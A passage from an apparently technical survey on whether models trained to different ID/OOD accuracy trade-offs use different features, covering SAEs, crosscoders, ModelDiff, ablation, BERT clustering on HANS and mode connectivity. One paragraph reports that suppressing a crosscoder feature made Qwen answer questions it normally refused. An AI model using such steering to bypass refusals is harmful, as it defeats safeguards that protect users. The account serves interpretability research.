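Probes test a model's activations for one named feature at a time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 datasets on activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. Most of the probes used logistic regression on the activations at the last word or word fragment of each text. They were scored by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

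To compare models A and C, a researcher would train the same kind of probe on the same examples for both. The examples must not contain the spurious correlation. On images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the Waterbirds training set, a probe for the kind of bird could reach 95% from the background alone, and so seem to find a bird feature in a model that has none. Even a successful probe on suitable examples shows only that the model contains the feature, not that the model uses it. If the probe fails, the model may still contain the feature in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

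### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can turn up features that nobody thought to test for. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder converts an activation vector x into a long list f in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation x̂ by adding up learned directions dᵢ, each multiplied by the matching entry fᵢ. In its basic form, training minimises

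‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the other term keeps the number of active entries small. Ideally each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as water or a hooked bill.

One way to compare two models is to train an SAE on A and apply it to both A and C. The first thing to check is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

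where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than guessing the average every time. Feature overlap can then be defined as the number of dictionary features active in both models on the same inputs, divided by the number active in at least one of them.

Overlap means little if the SAE reconstructs C badly. Suppose both models represent water, but C's direction for it is 60 degrees away from A's. A's dictionary entry picks up only half the length of C's signal, which leaves 75% of its variance unexplained. If a signal that weak doesn't activate the encoder, the researcher will wrongly conclude that C has no water feature. Fine-tuning can move a model's activations in this way, so the SAE measurements on CLIP, an image model discussed later, also need a check of reconstruction quality.

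Even with a low FVU, an SAE can miss a feature the model uses. In the small network above, missing the hard property would add only about 0.05 to the SAE's FVU. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) makes the general point that squared error favours features with high variance, so an SAE may leave out others that matter to the computation.

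Training a separate SAE for each model avoids the bad fit, but two SAEs can learn different features even from the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so they were not just noise.

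An overlap of 30% between A's SAE and C's SAE would therefore not be evidence that the models differ, since two SAEs trained on the same model can overlap that little. More training data helps, but SAEs need far more of it to learn stable features than to reconstruct activations well. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or word fragments). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was almost as good as with 500 million, but only 2% of the features matched, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens.

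SAE features can also fail when the inputs change, a serious problem for studying OOD behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on SAE features with logistic regression on the raw activations. On eight datasets with shifted test examples, such as translated text, the SAE probes often generalised worse. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded only to the English words. Removing features that looked spurious helped some of the probes, but recovered only a small part of the loss. So if a feature stops activating on OOD inputs, the model may have stopped representing the concept, or the feature may have been narrower than its label.

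### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. Both models receive the same input, the encoder combines their activations into one list of features, and separate decoders rebuild the activations of each. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as

Σₘ ‖xᵐ − x̂ᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖

where m stands for model A or model B, and the average runs over inputs. Each feature now has two directions, one for each model, and their lengths show where it matters. The ratio

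Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

is about 0.5 for a shared feature, near 1 for a feature exclusive to A, and near 0 for one exclusive to B. This solves the matching problem, because feature 512 is the same dictionary entry for both models. The ratio still measures how strongly a feature appears in the activations, which is different from how strongly it affects the output. Two classifiers on the same frozen features would have no exclusive features at all.

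Crosscoders are biased towards shared features because a shared feature reduces the error in both models, while an exclusive one reduces it in only one. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, an exclusive feature therefore has to respond to more inputs to be included. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and that many responded to unrelated things. Reserving some dictionary entries for shared features and penalizing their activity less made the exclusive features easier to interpret. The researchers leave open whether exclusive features reflect real differences in how the models compute or more superficial differences in representation.

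Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models with different architectures. Their version divides the dictionary in advance into features exclusive to A, features exclusive to B and shared features. One model's exclusive features cannot contribute to reconstructing the other model's activations. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using 100 million matched pairs of activations. Their crosscoder had an FVU of 0.183, the same as an ordinary crosscoder.

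To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map from that model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the feature's direction. They then added the original and translated directions to the respective models' activations, a technique called steering, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Amplifying it made Qwen produce propaganda, and suppressing it made Qwen answer questions it normally refused. The translated direction had almost no effect on Llama.

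This causal test goes further than a list of active features. But Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that most of the features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the party feature appeared in all five runs and a feature for American exceptionalism in four, while some narrower features appeared in only two or three. Although the party feature is classed as exclusive to Qwen, Llama may well have the concept of agreement with the party, without a direction for it that matches Qwen's.

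Llama and Qwen are general-purpose models, and the comparison does not place them on a trade-off frontier. The method may be harder to apply to models on a frontier, because they often start from the same pretrained network. In early experiments comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble isolating features exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found in such comparisons that the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, which responded to similar contexts. Counting those features as real differences would exaggerate how much the models differ.

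### Comparison through the training data

If two models use different features, they should learn from different training examples. A model that recognises spiders by their webs learns most from pictures with webs. Shah and colleagues' ModelDiff uses this idea to compare two training procedures on the same data, without requiring a guess in advance about how they differ.

1. For each procedure, train many models on random subsets of the training data and record each model's output on every test example.
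2. For each test example, fit a linear model that predicts the output from which training examples were in the subset. Its weights, θ, show how much each training example affects that prediction. Scale each list of weights to length 1.
3. Remove from the first procedure's weights the part that points in the same direction as the second's: θ(1∖2) = θ(1) − (θ(1)·θ(2)) θ(2).
4. Use principal component analysis to find the directions that account for most of what remains across all test examples, and collect the test examples that fit each direction best.
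5. Look for what these examples have in common, add that feature to other images, and measure how the models from each procedure respond.

For example, suppose there are two training images, one of a spider on a leaf and the other of a spider on a web. If the weights for a test image are (0.6, 0.8) under procedure 1 and (1, 0) under procedure 2, the remainder after the subtraction is (0, 0.8), so only the web image still has weight.

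The web example comes from Shah and colleagues, who compared image classifiers trained with and without standard data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. ModelDiff identified a group of images showing spiders on webs. Overlaying a faint web on other images then raised the average confidence in "spider" by 11% for models trained with augmentation and by 1% for those trained without. On Waterbirds, pretraining on ImageNet removed one spurious feature and introduced another. A yellow patch raised confidence in "landbird" by 12% for networks trained from scratch and lowered it for pretrained networks. Human faces in the background raised it by up to 4% for the pretrained networks and had no significant effect on the others.

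These comparisons don't hold ID accuracy equal (it was 89% with augmentation and 81% without, and 89.1% with pretraining and 63.9% from scratch), and there is no evidence that they run along a frontier. But the web result shows that a procedure with higher ID accuracy can rely more on a particular spurious feature.

ModelDiff found similar directions when Shah and colleagues kept only the test examples on which both procedures gave the same prediction, so it can detect differences that comparing outputs would miss. It has two main drawbacks for work on the frontier. Training so many models takes a lot of computation, though *TRAK* (2023) reproduced the spider-web result with a hundredth as much. The weights also describe a procedure's average behaviour over many models, so if half the models trained from different seeds rely on the bird and half rely on the background, the average describes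 neither group.

### Switching off internal parts

Ablation tests how much a model relies on an internal component, such as a neuron, a group of neurons or an SAE feature. Researchers set the component to zero or to its average value and measure how the predictions change. In the bird classifiers, setting g to zero leaves a model that predicts from the bird alone.

The effect of removing g depends heavily on the images. When bird and background conflict, removing g changes 20% of the predictions at w = 0.2 and 80% at w = 0.8. On images mixed like the training set, where only one background in 20 conflicts with the bird, it changes 1% and 4%. A researcher who ran the ablation only on ID images might conclude that neither model relies much on the background. In real networks, the same ablation can also work differently on unfamiliar data, as a later section describes.

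Ghosh and colleagues used a standard test called spurious correlation removal. It ablates a few SAE features linked to an unwanted cue and checks whether a classifier stops using the cue but still uses the intended signal. Training the SAE on more data did not consistently improve the result, so a failed ablation may be due to a poor choice of SAE.

Lee and colleagues list three further problems with interventions on features. An intervention may affect several behaviours at once, it may work on some inputs but fail on similar ones, and several different features may appear to control the same behaviour. They illustrate the third problem with a hypothetical translation model whose training data mention only male doctors. A neuron that favours masculine words could represent "doctor" or "male", and no test on similar sentences could show which. The same problem arises when bird type always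 matches background, so an ablation needs to be tested on images where the two do not match.

### Designing a study of the frontier

The training method can affect how easily a feature can be found, even when models behave the same. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small language models to show harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They made 96 more by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to identify the quirk from the models' activations. A language model trained to describe activations succeeded 41.1% of the time on the directly trained models and 16.3% on the distilled ones. The best results generally required comparison with a reference model, such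 as the same model before the quirk was added.

Models on the frontier between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are often trained with different methods, such as ERM and group DRO. A feature found only in the ERM model may still be present in the group DRO model but harder to detect. If the models start from the same pretrained model, that model can serve as the reference for all of them. A study should also plant a known feature in models trained with each method and check that its tools can find the feature in all of them.

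Each point on the frontier needs models trained with several seeds. With only one model per point, a difference between seeds, which was large on Camelyon17, could be mistaken for a difference along the frontier. The results for each seed should be reported along with the average, in case models trained with different seeds use different strategies.

The models must also be on the frontier. On 1,000 test images, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so researchers should choose the models on one pair of ID and OOD test sets and confirm the trade-off on another pair. They should also include a control with equal ID accuracy, such as the early-stopped ERM model on Waterbirds.

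All the models have to be described with the same set of features. These could be features labelled by humans, or a dictionary trained on activations from every model and from both distributions. If a dictionary is used, its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) has to be low for each model on each distribution, and the main findings should hold when the dictionary is retrained with a different random seed. The feature overlap between models A and C is informative only when compared with the overlap between two versions of A trained with different random seeds.

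Finally, the comparison needs a causal test with a prediction made beforehand. If A gets its higher ID accuracy by relying more on the background, removing the background feature from A should lower its ID accuracy and raise its OOD accuracy, bringing it closer to C. Removing that feature from C should have a smaller effect, and removing random features of similar size should not have this effect on either model. If C instead has a bill feature that A lacks, removing it from C should lower OOD accuracy, and no reweighting of A's existing features should bring A up to C's original OOD accuracy. Either explanation should also predict how the two models will rank on a third dataset that was not used to find the features.

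## Do text classifiers trained on the same data follow different strategies?

Juneja and colleagues compared text classifiers mainly on natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. A model that only checks whether the hypothesis's words appear in the premise would answer "entailment" for both premises.

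### A test for three shortcuts

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a diagnostic set for detecting this shortcut and two narrower ones. The table gives, for each shortcut, an example where it fails. The counts come from MNLI, which has about 392,000 training pairs from several genres of text.

| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" when the hypothesis | Example where it fails | MNLI cases for and against |
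|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | "The doctor visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 2,158 and 261 |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 |
| Constituent | is a complete phrase or clause of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 |

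The heuristics are nested, so the counts for lexical overlap include those for the other two. Each heuristic is correct in about 90% or more of the cases where it applies. In 133 of the 261 cases that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle those cases with a separate rule about negation and still rely on the heuristic.

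HANS contains 10,000 template-generated examples for each heuristic. The heuristic gives the right answer in half of them and wrongly answers "entailment" in the other half. The nouns and verbs are chosen to make the sentences plausible in either direction, so a model can't rely on guessing that doctors visit lawyers more often than lawyers visit doctors. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label, "not entailed", so random guessing would score 50%. A model that always followed a heuristic would score 0% on the examples where that heuristic fails. Below, "overlap accuracy" means accuracy on the examples where the lexical-overlap heuristic fails, and "constituent accuracy" means accuracy on those where the constituent heuristic fails.

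### One hundred runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training examples, differing only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples.

The models were very similar on MNLI. Their ID accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of labels on average. On HANS, overlap accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. Constituent and subsequence accuracy varied less, from 3% to 24% and from 1% to 14% respectively.

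The models' accuracy varied more on some lexical-overlap constructions than on others. It ranged from 0% to 66% on sentences with subject and object swapped, such as the doctor and lawyer pair, but never exceeded 4% on passives. Nearly every model took "The senators were helped by the managers" to entail "The senators helped the managers". So even the most accurate models had not learned a general rule about who did what to whom.

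A model could also raise its overlap accuracy by answering "entailment" less often. This can't explain most of the variation, because every model scored between 93% and 98% on the overlap examples where entailment is correct. The best model on false entailments rejected 55% of them and at most 7% of the true ones, while the worst rejected 5% of the false ones and at least 2% of the true ones, so the best model must have been better at telling them apart. High accuracy on false entailments alone would not have shown this. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), classifiers that received a graph of each sentence's meaning along with its text answered "not entailed" for about 87% of HANS examples, although only half of them have that label.

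### Finding groups from the weights

Variation between runs does not by itself show that there are distinct strategies. The models could form a continuous range, from heavy to light use of one shortcut. Juneja and colleagues looked for groups among the same 100 models by studying the loss between them. Because the models have the same architecture, their weights can be averaged:

θ(α) = αθA + (1 − α)θB

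As α goes from 0 to 1, the model moves in a straight line from B to A. Juneja and colleagues took the five models with the highest overlap accuracy and the five with the lowest, and measured the MNLI loss at steps of 0.1 along the lines between them. The loss usually rose little or not at all between two models from the same end of the ranking, but there was typically a clear rise between a model from the top and one from the bottom.

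Barrier height measures how far the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the losses of the two models:

BH(θA, θB) = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − αL(θA) − (1 − α)L(θB)]

This can miss a barrier in the middle. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. It never rises above 0.50, so the barrier height is zero, yet there is a rise of 0.15 between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier height on any part of the line:

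CG(θA, θB) = max over β and γ of BH(θ(β), θ(γ)), with β and γ between 0 and 1

In the example, the convexity gap is 0.15.

They calculated this gap for every pair of models and applied spectral clustering, which groups models with small gaps between them. This produced one cluster of 88 models and another of 12. The clustering used only the loss on MNLI, but it also separated the models by their behaviour on HANS. Mean overlap accuracy was 30.1% in the larger cluster and 9.6% in the smaller one, where no model reached 16%.

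A model's position relative to the two cluster centres is more informative than its cluster membership alone. The cluster means and standard deviations imply that membership explains only about 30% of the variance in overlap accuracy. Most of the rest is variation within the larger cluster, which has a standard deviation of 11 points. Models near the boundary of that cluster also behave somewhat more like those in the smaller one.

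Juneja and colleagues also tested whether sharpness could explain the results. A model is in a sharp minimum if small changes to its weights raise the loss a lot, and some researchers think that models in flatter minima generalise better. If the models with low overlap accuracy were in sharper minima, this might explain the barriers around them. But sharpness predicted overlap accuracy much less well than the clusters did. One likely reason is that sharpness describes the loss around a single model. Two separate low-loss regions, or basins, can be equally flat, so we have to compare models to find out that the basins are separate.

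Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the clusters along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, so a loss barrier separates the clusters only along straight lines. The next section discusses whether such a barrier means that two models work differently.

### Each cluster has its own heuristic

Juneja and colleagues call models with high lexical overlap accuracy "generalising" and those with low accuracy "heuristic". But the models in the larger cluster, which do better on overlap, use a different heuristic. When the models were ranked by constituent accuracy instead, the best ones tended to be in the smaller cluster.

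They describe the smaller cluster as behaving like a bag of words, a model that treats a sentence as an unordered set of words. The larger cluster is more sensitive to syntax, but its models tend to treat any complete clause in the premise as true. They are more likely to reject the inference from "The doctor visited the lawyer" to "The lawyer visited the doctor", but also more likely to infer from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. Which cluster generalises better therefore depends on the diagnostic set.

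Neither description fits perfectly. Since the heuristics are nested, a model that strictly followed lexical overlap would answer "entailment" on every HANS example and have a constituent accuracy of zero, so the smaller cluster's advantage on constituent examples must come from something else. Juneja and colleagues suggest that these models avoid the constituent heuristic because they have not learned syntax. They may respond to single words such as "if" and "unless", which a bag-of-words model can do. The larger cluster still gets 70% of the non-entailed overlap examples wrong, so its models use syntax only some of the time.

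The strategies are named after the models' behaviour on HANS. The weights and losses can be used to group the models, but they don't show what the models compute. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the ten best and ten worst of the same BERT models on lexical overlap. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and measured accuracy on MNLI. Joining the models early in the network barely reduced accuracy. Joining them after about three quarters of the layers reduced it sharply when the models came from different groups, but barely when they came from the same group.

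This suggests that the models process sentences similarly at first and diverge near the end. That divergence would be expected if they had the same features and weighted them differently, but the late layers might also compute different features. A combined model could even fail because the two networks store the same information in different directions. A later section covers studies of BERT's attention heads, which give more direct evidence.

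### Paraphrases and grammar

Juneja and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other tasks. They trained 100 BERT models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is deciding whether two questions are duplicates. As the diagnostic set they used PAWS-QQP, which contains pairs with nearly the same words in a different order. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (2022) gives the example of running from the Grand Canyon to California and running from California to the Grand Canyon. A model that relies on lexical overlap would call these paraphrases.

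The other task was CoLA, in which a model decides whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. It should accept "Betsy buttered the toast" and reject "Betsy buttered at the toast". The OOD sentences come from different linguistics papers, so they test whether a model can recognise kinds of unacceptable sentences it has not seen. Substantial barriers separated only one of the 48 models from the others. The table shows the mean results for each cluster. F1 combines precision and recall, and Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones.

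| Training task | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | ID accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | Overlap accuracy on HANS | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | ID F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | ID Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | OOD Matthews correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The QQP result is much weaker than the MNLI result. The clusters differ by only 0.012 on PAWS-QQP, and both scores are low. If 28% of the pairs were real duplicates, a model that always answered "duplicate" would have an F1 of 0.44. Juneja and colleagues say that sensitivity to word order may not correctly describe how the QQP clusters differ. On CoLA, the separate model had the better OOD result, but one model is too little evidence for a second strategy.

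### Can a model change clusters during training?

To test whether models in the smaller cluster simply need more training, Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary of the smaller cluster moved towards the larger one, but those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. A model's eventual cluster may therefore be predictable before training ends.

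The clusters also depend on how fine-tuning begins. When Juneja and colleagues trained the final classifier alone before training the whole network, the barriers on MNLI shrank and the runs no longer formed several clear clusters. Training the classifier alone is a convex problem, with no separate minima where different runs could settle, so all the runs should begin the second stage from about the same place.

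Some models switch between strategies during training. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moved the first auxiliary verb instead of the one in the main clause would produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the right answer on all the training questions, and every model reached 100% in-distribution accuracy.

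The OOD results depended on other sentences in the training data, which the models only had to copy. When none of these sentences had a clause between the subject and its verb, like the one in the unicorn sentence, the models failed to learn the correct rule with all 50 random seeds. With a mixture of sentence types, some runs kept switching between the rules, so their OOD accuracy rose and fell. The runs that became stable ended at either 0% or 100% OOD accuracy. This comparison truly holds ID accuracy equal and separates the strategies much more cleanly than the one on MNLI, but the data were artificial and designed to be consistent with both rules.

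### Is this a comparison along the frontier?

Whether the MNLI clusters show a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy depends on which OOD examples are used. On lexical overlap examples there is no trade-off, because the larger cluster is better by 0.5 points on ID accuracy and by 20.5 points on overlap accuracy, much as the invented bird classifier A beats E on both measures. The clusters have nearly equal ID accuracy, but the small difference is consistent, since the standard deviation within each cluster is only 0.2 points.

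A sceptic could therefore say that the smaller cluster is just slightly worse at the task. Juneja and colleagues reply that the smaller cluster's best model on each measure is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on overlap accuracy, but only 1.0 below on ID accuracy. However, the cluster means differ more on ID accuracy (2.5 standard deviations) than on overlap accuracy (1.9). On QQP, they differ by 7.0 standard deviations on ID accuracy and 2.4 on PAWS-QQP accuracy. Another problem is that Juneja and colleagues used the same validation examples to find the clusters and to measure ID accuracy. When they used the training loss instead, they still found a strong relation between the clusters and overlap accuracy.

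The constituent examples are better evidence that the smaller cluster isn't merely worse in general, because its models tend to do better on them. Across the 100 runs, models with higher accuracy on these examples tended to have lower ID accuracy, so there is a small trade-off when the constituent examples are the OOD data. The models with higher ID accuracy appear to use more syntax, and they make more mistakes on these examples because they rely too heavily on complete clauses. This is some evidence that models at different points on the trade-off use different features, although ID accuracy varies by just over one point and even the best constituent accuracy is far below chance.

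The trade-off may arise because sensitivity to syntax improves ID accuracy on many examples where the constituent heuristic doesn't apply, and also leads models to use that heuristic. This is more likely than the heuristic itself improving ID accuracy, since it probably applies to too few examples to explain the difference. Only about 1,060 of the 392,000 MNLI training pairs have a hypothesis that is a constituent of the premise. If the validation set has the same mix, about 27 of its 9,815 examples do, but the ID difference between the clusters is equivalent to about 49 examples.

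### Newer and larger models

The clear clusters may be specific to BERT. RoBERTa has the same architecture but was pretrained for longer, with some other changes to its training. The RoBERTa models that Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI had much better overlap accuracy and formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERT models.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested which shortcuts BERT and RoBERTa rely on. It used a language model to remove a cue from an example without changing the relation between the sentences, then measured the change in the classifier's prediction. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. Both models relied on overlap in all three random seeds, while three cues for contradiction affected BERT in every seed and RoBERTa in none. For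 each model, the same cues mattered in all three seeds, but if 12% of runs followed a different strategy, three runs would miss it about two thirds of the time.

Larger models often do better on HANS, but the results still vary between runs. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 16 examples per run. When they chose the best point in each training run by its HANS accuracy, most runs of the three largest models were at least as accurate on the lexical-overlap part of HANS as on MNLI. When they chose by ID accuracy, only the largest models did well. The runs also used different training examples, so their differences cannot be attributed to the random seed alone.

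In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without fine-tuning them, and also found that larger models were more accurate on HANS. Medium-sized models are still biased towards "entailment". *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that, with the method it labels "Prompt", Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B score about 92% or 93% on MNLI and 99% on the entailed HANS examples, but only 42% and 43% on the non-entailed ones. The 100 BERT models averaged about 15% on the non-entailed examples.

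Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, come closer to testing for a trade-off in a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on different amounts of MNLI data and then trained it further on examples written by another copy of the model. They expected MNLI accuracy to rise and HANS accuracy to fall, but this happened clearly for only one of the six starting points, the model first trained on 20,000 examples. When they selected the synthetic examples so that complete word overlap always meant entailment, overlap accuracy fell towards zero. The training data can therefore push a 7-billion-parameter model towards the word-overlap shortcut, but ordinary gains on MNLI do not reliably do so.

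None of these studies repeats the clustering on a larger model. Research on pretraining gives some reason to expect less variation between seeds as models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models pretrained with different seeds. The predictions diverged partway through training, then became more alike again only in the larger models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) found mostly consistent training across 50 runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with a few outliers. But all 100 BERT models started from the same pretrained weights and still varied widely on HANS, so similar pretraining does not guarantee that fine-tuned models will follow the same strategy.

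## Does a loss barrier between two models mean that they work differently?

Loss barriers separated the two clusters of BERT models, which also handled word order and clauses differently. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) propose more generally that two models must rely on different properties of the input if no straight line of low loss connects them. Researchers could use this rule to detect different strategies without a diagnostic set like HANS.

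### Mechanisms as invariances

Lubana and colleagues define a model's mechanism by the changes that the model ignores. They assume that independent hidden variables generate each input, such as one for the shape of an object and one for the background. An intervention gives one variable a new value and leaves the others alone. A model with weights θ is invariant to interventions on variable i if its loss on the dataset D stays the same on average:

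L(θ; D) = average over α of L(θ; D with variable i set to α)

Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. For example, a classifier that uses only the bird in an image is dissimilar to one that uses only the background, because only the first is invariant to changes in the background.

This definition is about whether a model relies on a feature, not whether the feature is present, and it ignores the degree of reliance. The bird classifiers with w = 0.2 and w = 0.8 both do worse when the backgrounds are random, so they count as similar, even though the second relies on the background far more. The result also depends on which interventions are tested, since models that react alike to new backgrounds may react differently to new lighting. This makes the rule hard to refute, because a defender can always look for one more intervention.

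### The conjecture and the theorem

Lubana and colleagues first argue that, in a large enough network, a continuous path of low loss, possibly curved, joins any two models that fit the training data, whatever their mechanisms. They rely on two earlier theorems. Simsek and colleagues' theorem requires only one extra neuron per layer, but it assumes that the smallest network able to fit the data has a single solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons. This assumption largely rules out solutions with different mechanisms. Nguyen's theorem avoids the assumption but requires a layer with about two neurons per training example, or 100,000 neurons for 50,000 images. For networks of ordinary size, the claim therefore rests mostly on experiments.

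The rule about barriers is a conjecture that two models are mechanistically dissimilar if they have no linear connection, even after allowing for symmetries of the architecture. Even if it is true, a missing barrier would not show that two models have the same mechanism.

What Lubana and colleagues prove is closer to the converse. They consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ relu(wⱼ · x)

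where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose two such networks fit the data perfectly, but one relies on a simple attribute and the other on a complex one, meaning one that takes more straight pieces to separate the classes. Then no reordering of the neurons gives them a linear connection. The proof has three steps:

1. On the straight line between two sets of weights, a neuron's output for a given input can bend upwards but never downwards. The average over neurons can stay constant only if no neuron switches on or off along the way, so linearly connected networks have the same neurons active on every input.
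2. Gradient descent tends to find the simplest attribute that predicts the labels, so only that attribute matters for each network.
3. Neurons that detect a complex attribute are active on a different share of inputs from neurons that detect a simple one, so the two networks' patterns of activity cannot match.

The theorem is that different mechanisms imply a barrier, but the conjecture is the converse, that a barrier implies different mechanisms. Proving the conjecture even for this small network would require showing that two networks with the same mechanism always have matching patterns after reordering. The experiments support this, since networks that relied on the same attribute could be joined, but the proof doesn't cover it.

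### Networks with planted cues

Lubana and colleagues tested the conjecture by adding cues to images. In one dataset, they put a 3-by-3-pixel box in CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that depended on the class. They trained some networks with the box and others without it. They tested both groups on images with the box present, absent or randomly placed, and on images with the box kept but the photograph replaced. Placing the box randomly greatly reduced the accuracy of the networks trained with it, but made no difference to those trained without it.

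No straight line of high accuracy joined the two kinds of network, even after reordering. Curved paths did:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks, and θ₁₂ is a third set of weights, trained to keep the loss low along the whole curve. On images with a random box or a replaced photograph, accuracy changed along these curves. So a network that classifies by the box can gradually turn into one that classifies by the object while its accuracy on the original kind of data hardly changes.

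The researchers also took networks trained with the box and fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without it. At small and medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their starting point and still based their predictions on the box when it was added back. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier separated them from their starting point, and they ignored the box. But networks whose original training images all contained the box had learned nothing about the objects, so even a small learning rate led to a new mechanism and a barrier.

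The bird classifiers show why fine-tuning on clean data may leave a cue in place. If every fine-tuning image has a blank background, g = 0 and the output b + wg doesn't depend on w. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is zero, so training doesn't change w. Images with random backgrounds would be more useful for removing the cue, because a large w would then cause errors.

### Using a barrier to remove a cue

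If a barrier implies a different mechanism, then creating one should change the mechanism. Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), which Lubana and colleagues designed on this principle, minimises

L(clean) + L(barrier) + L(invariance)/K

where K is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. For the barrier term, the method picks random points near the middle of the line between the new weights and the original ones, measures the loss there on images with the cue, and penalises its distance from 1. This pushes the loss in the middle up, but not without limit. The invariance term penalises differences between a class's average internal representation with the cue and without it.

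The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks originally trained with the box in 60% of images. Each method then used 2,500 clean images. The last column averages the first two, weighted to give accuracy on the original mixture. When the photograph is replaced, accuracy means agreement with the box, and guessing gives 10%.

| Method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Photograph replaced | Original mixture |
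|---|---|---|---|---|---|
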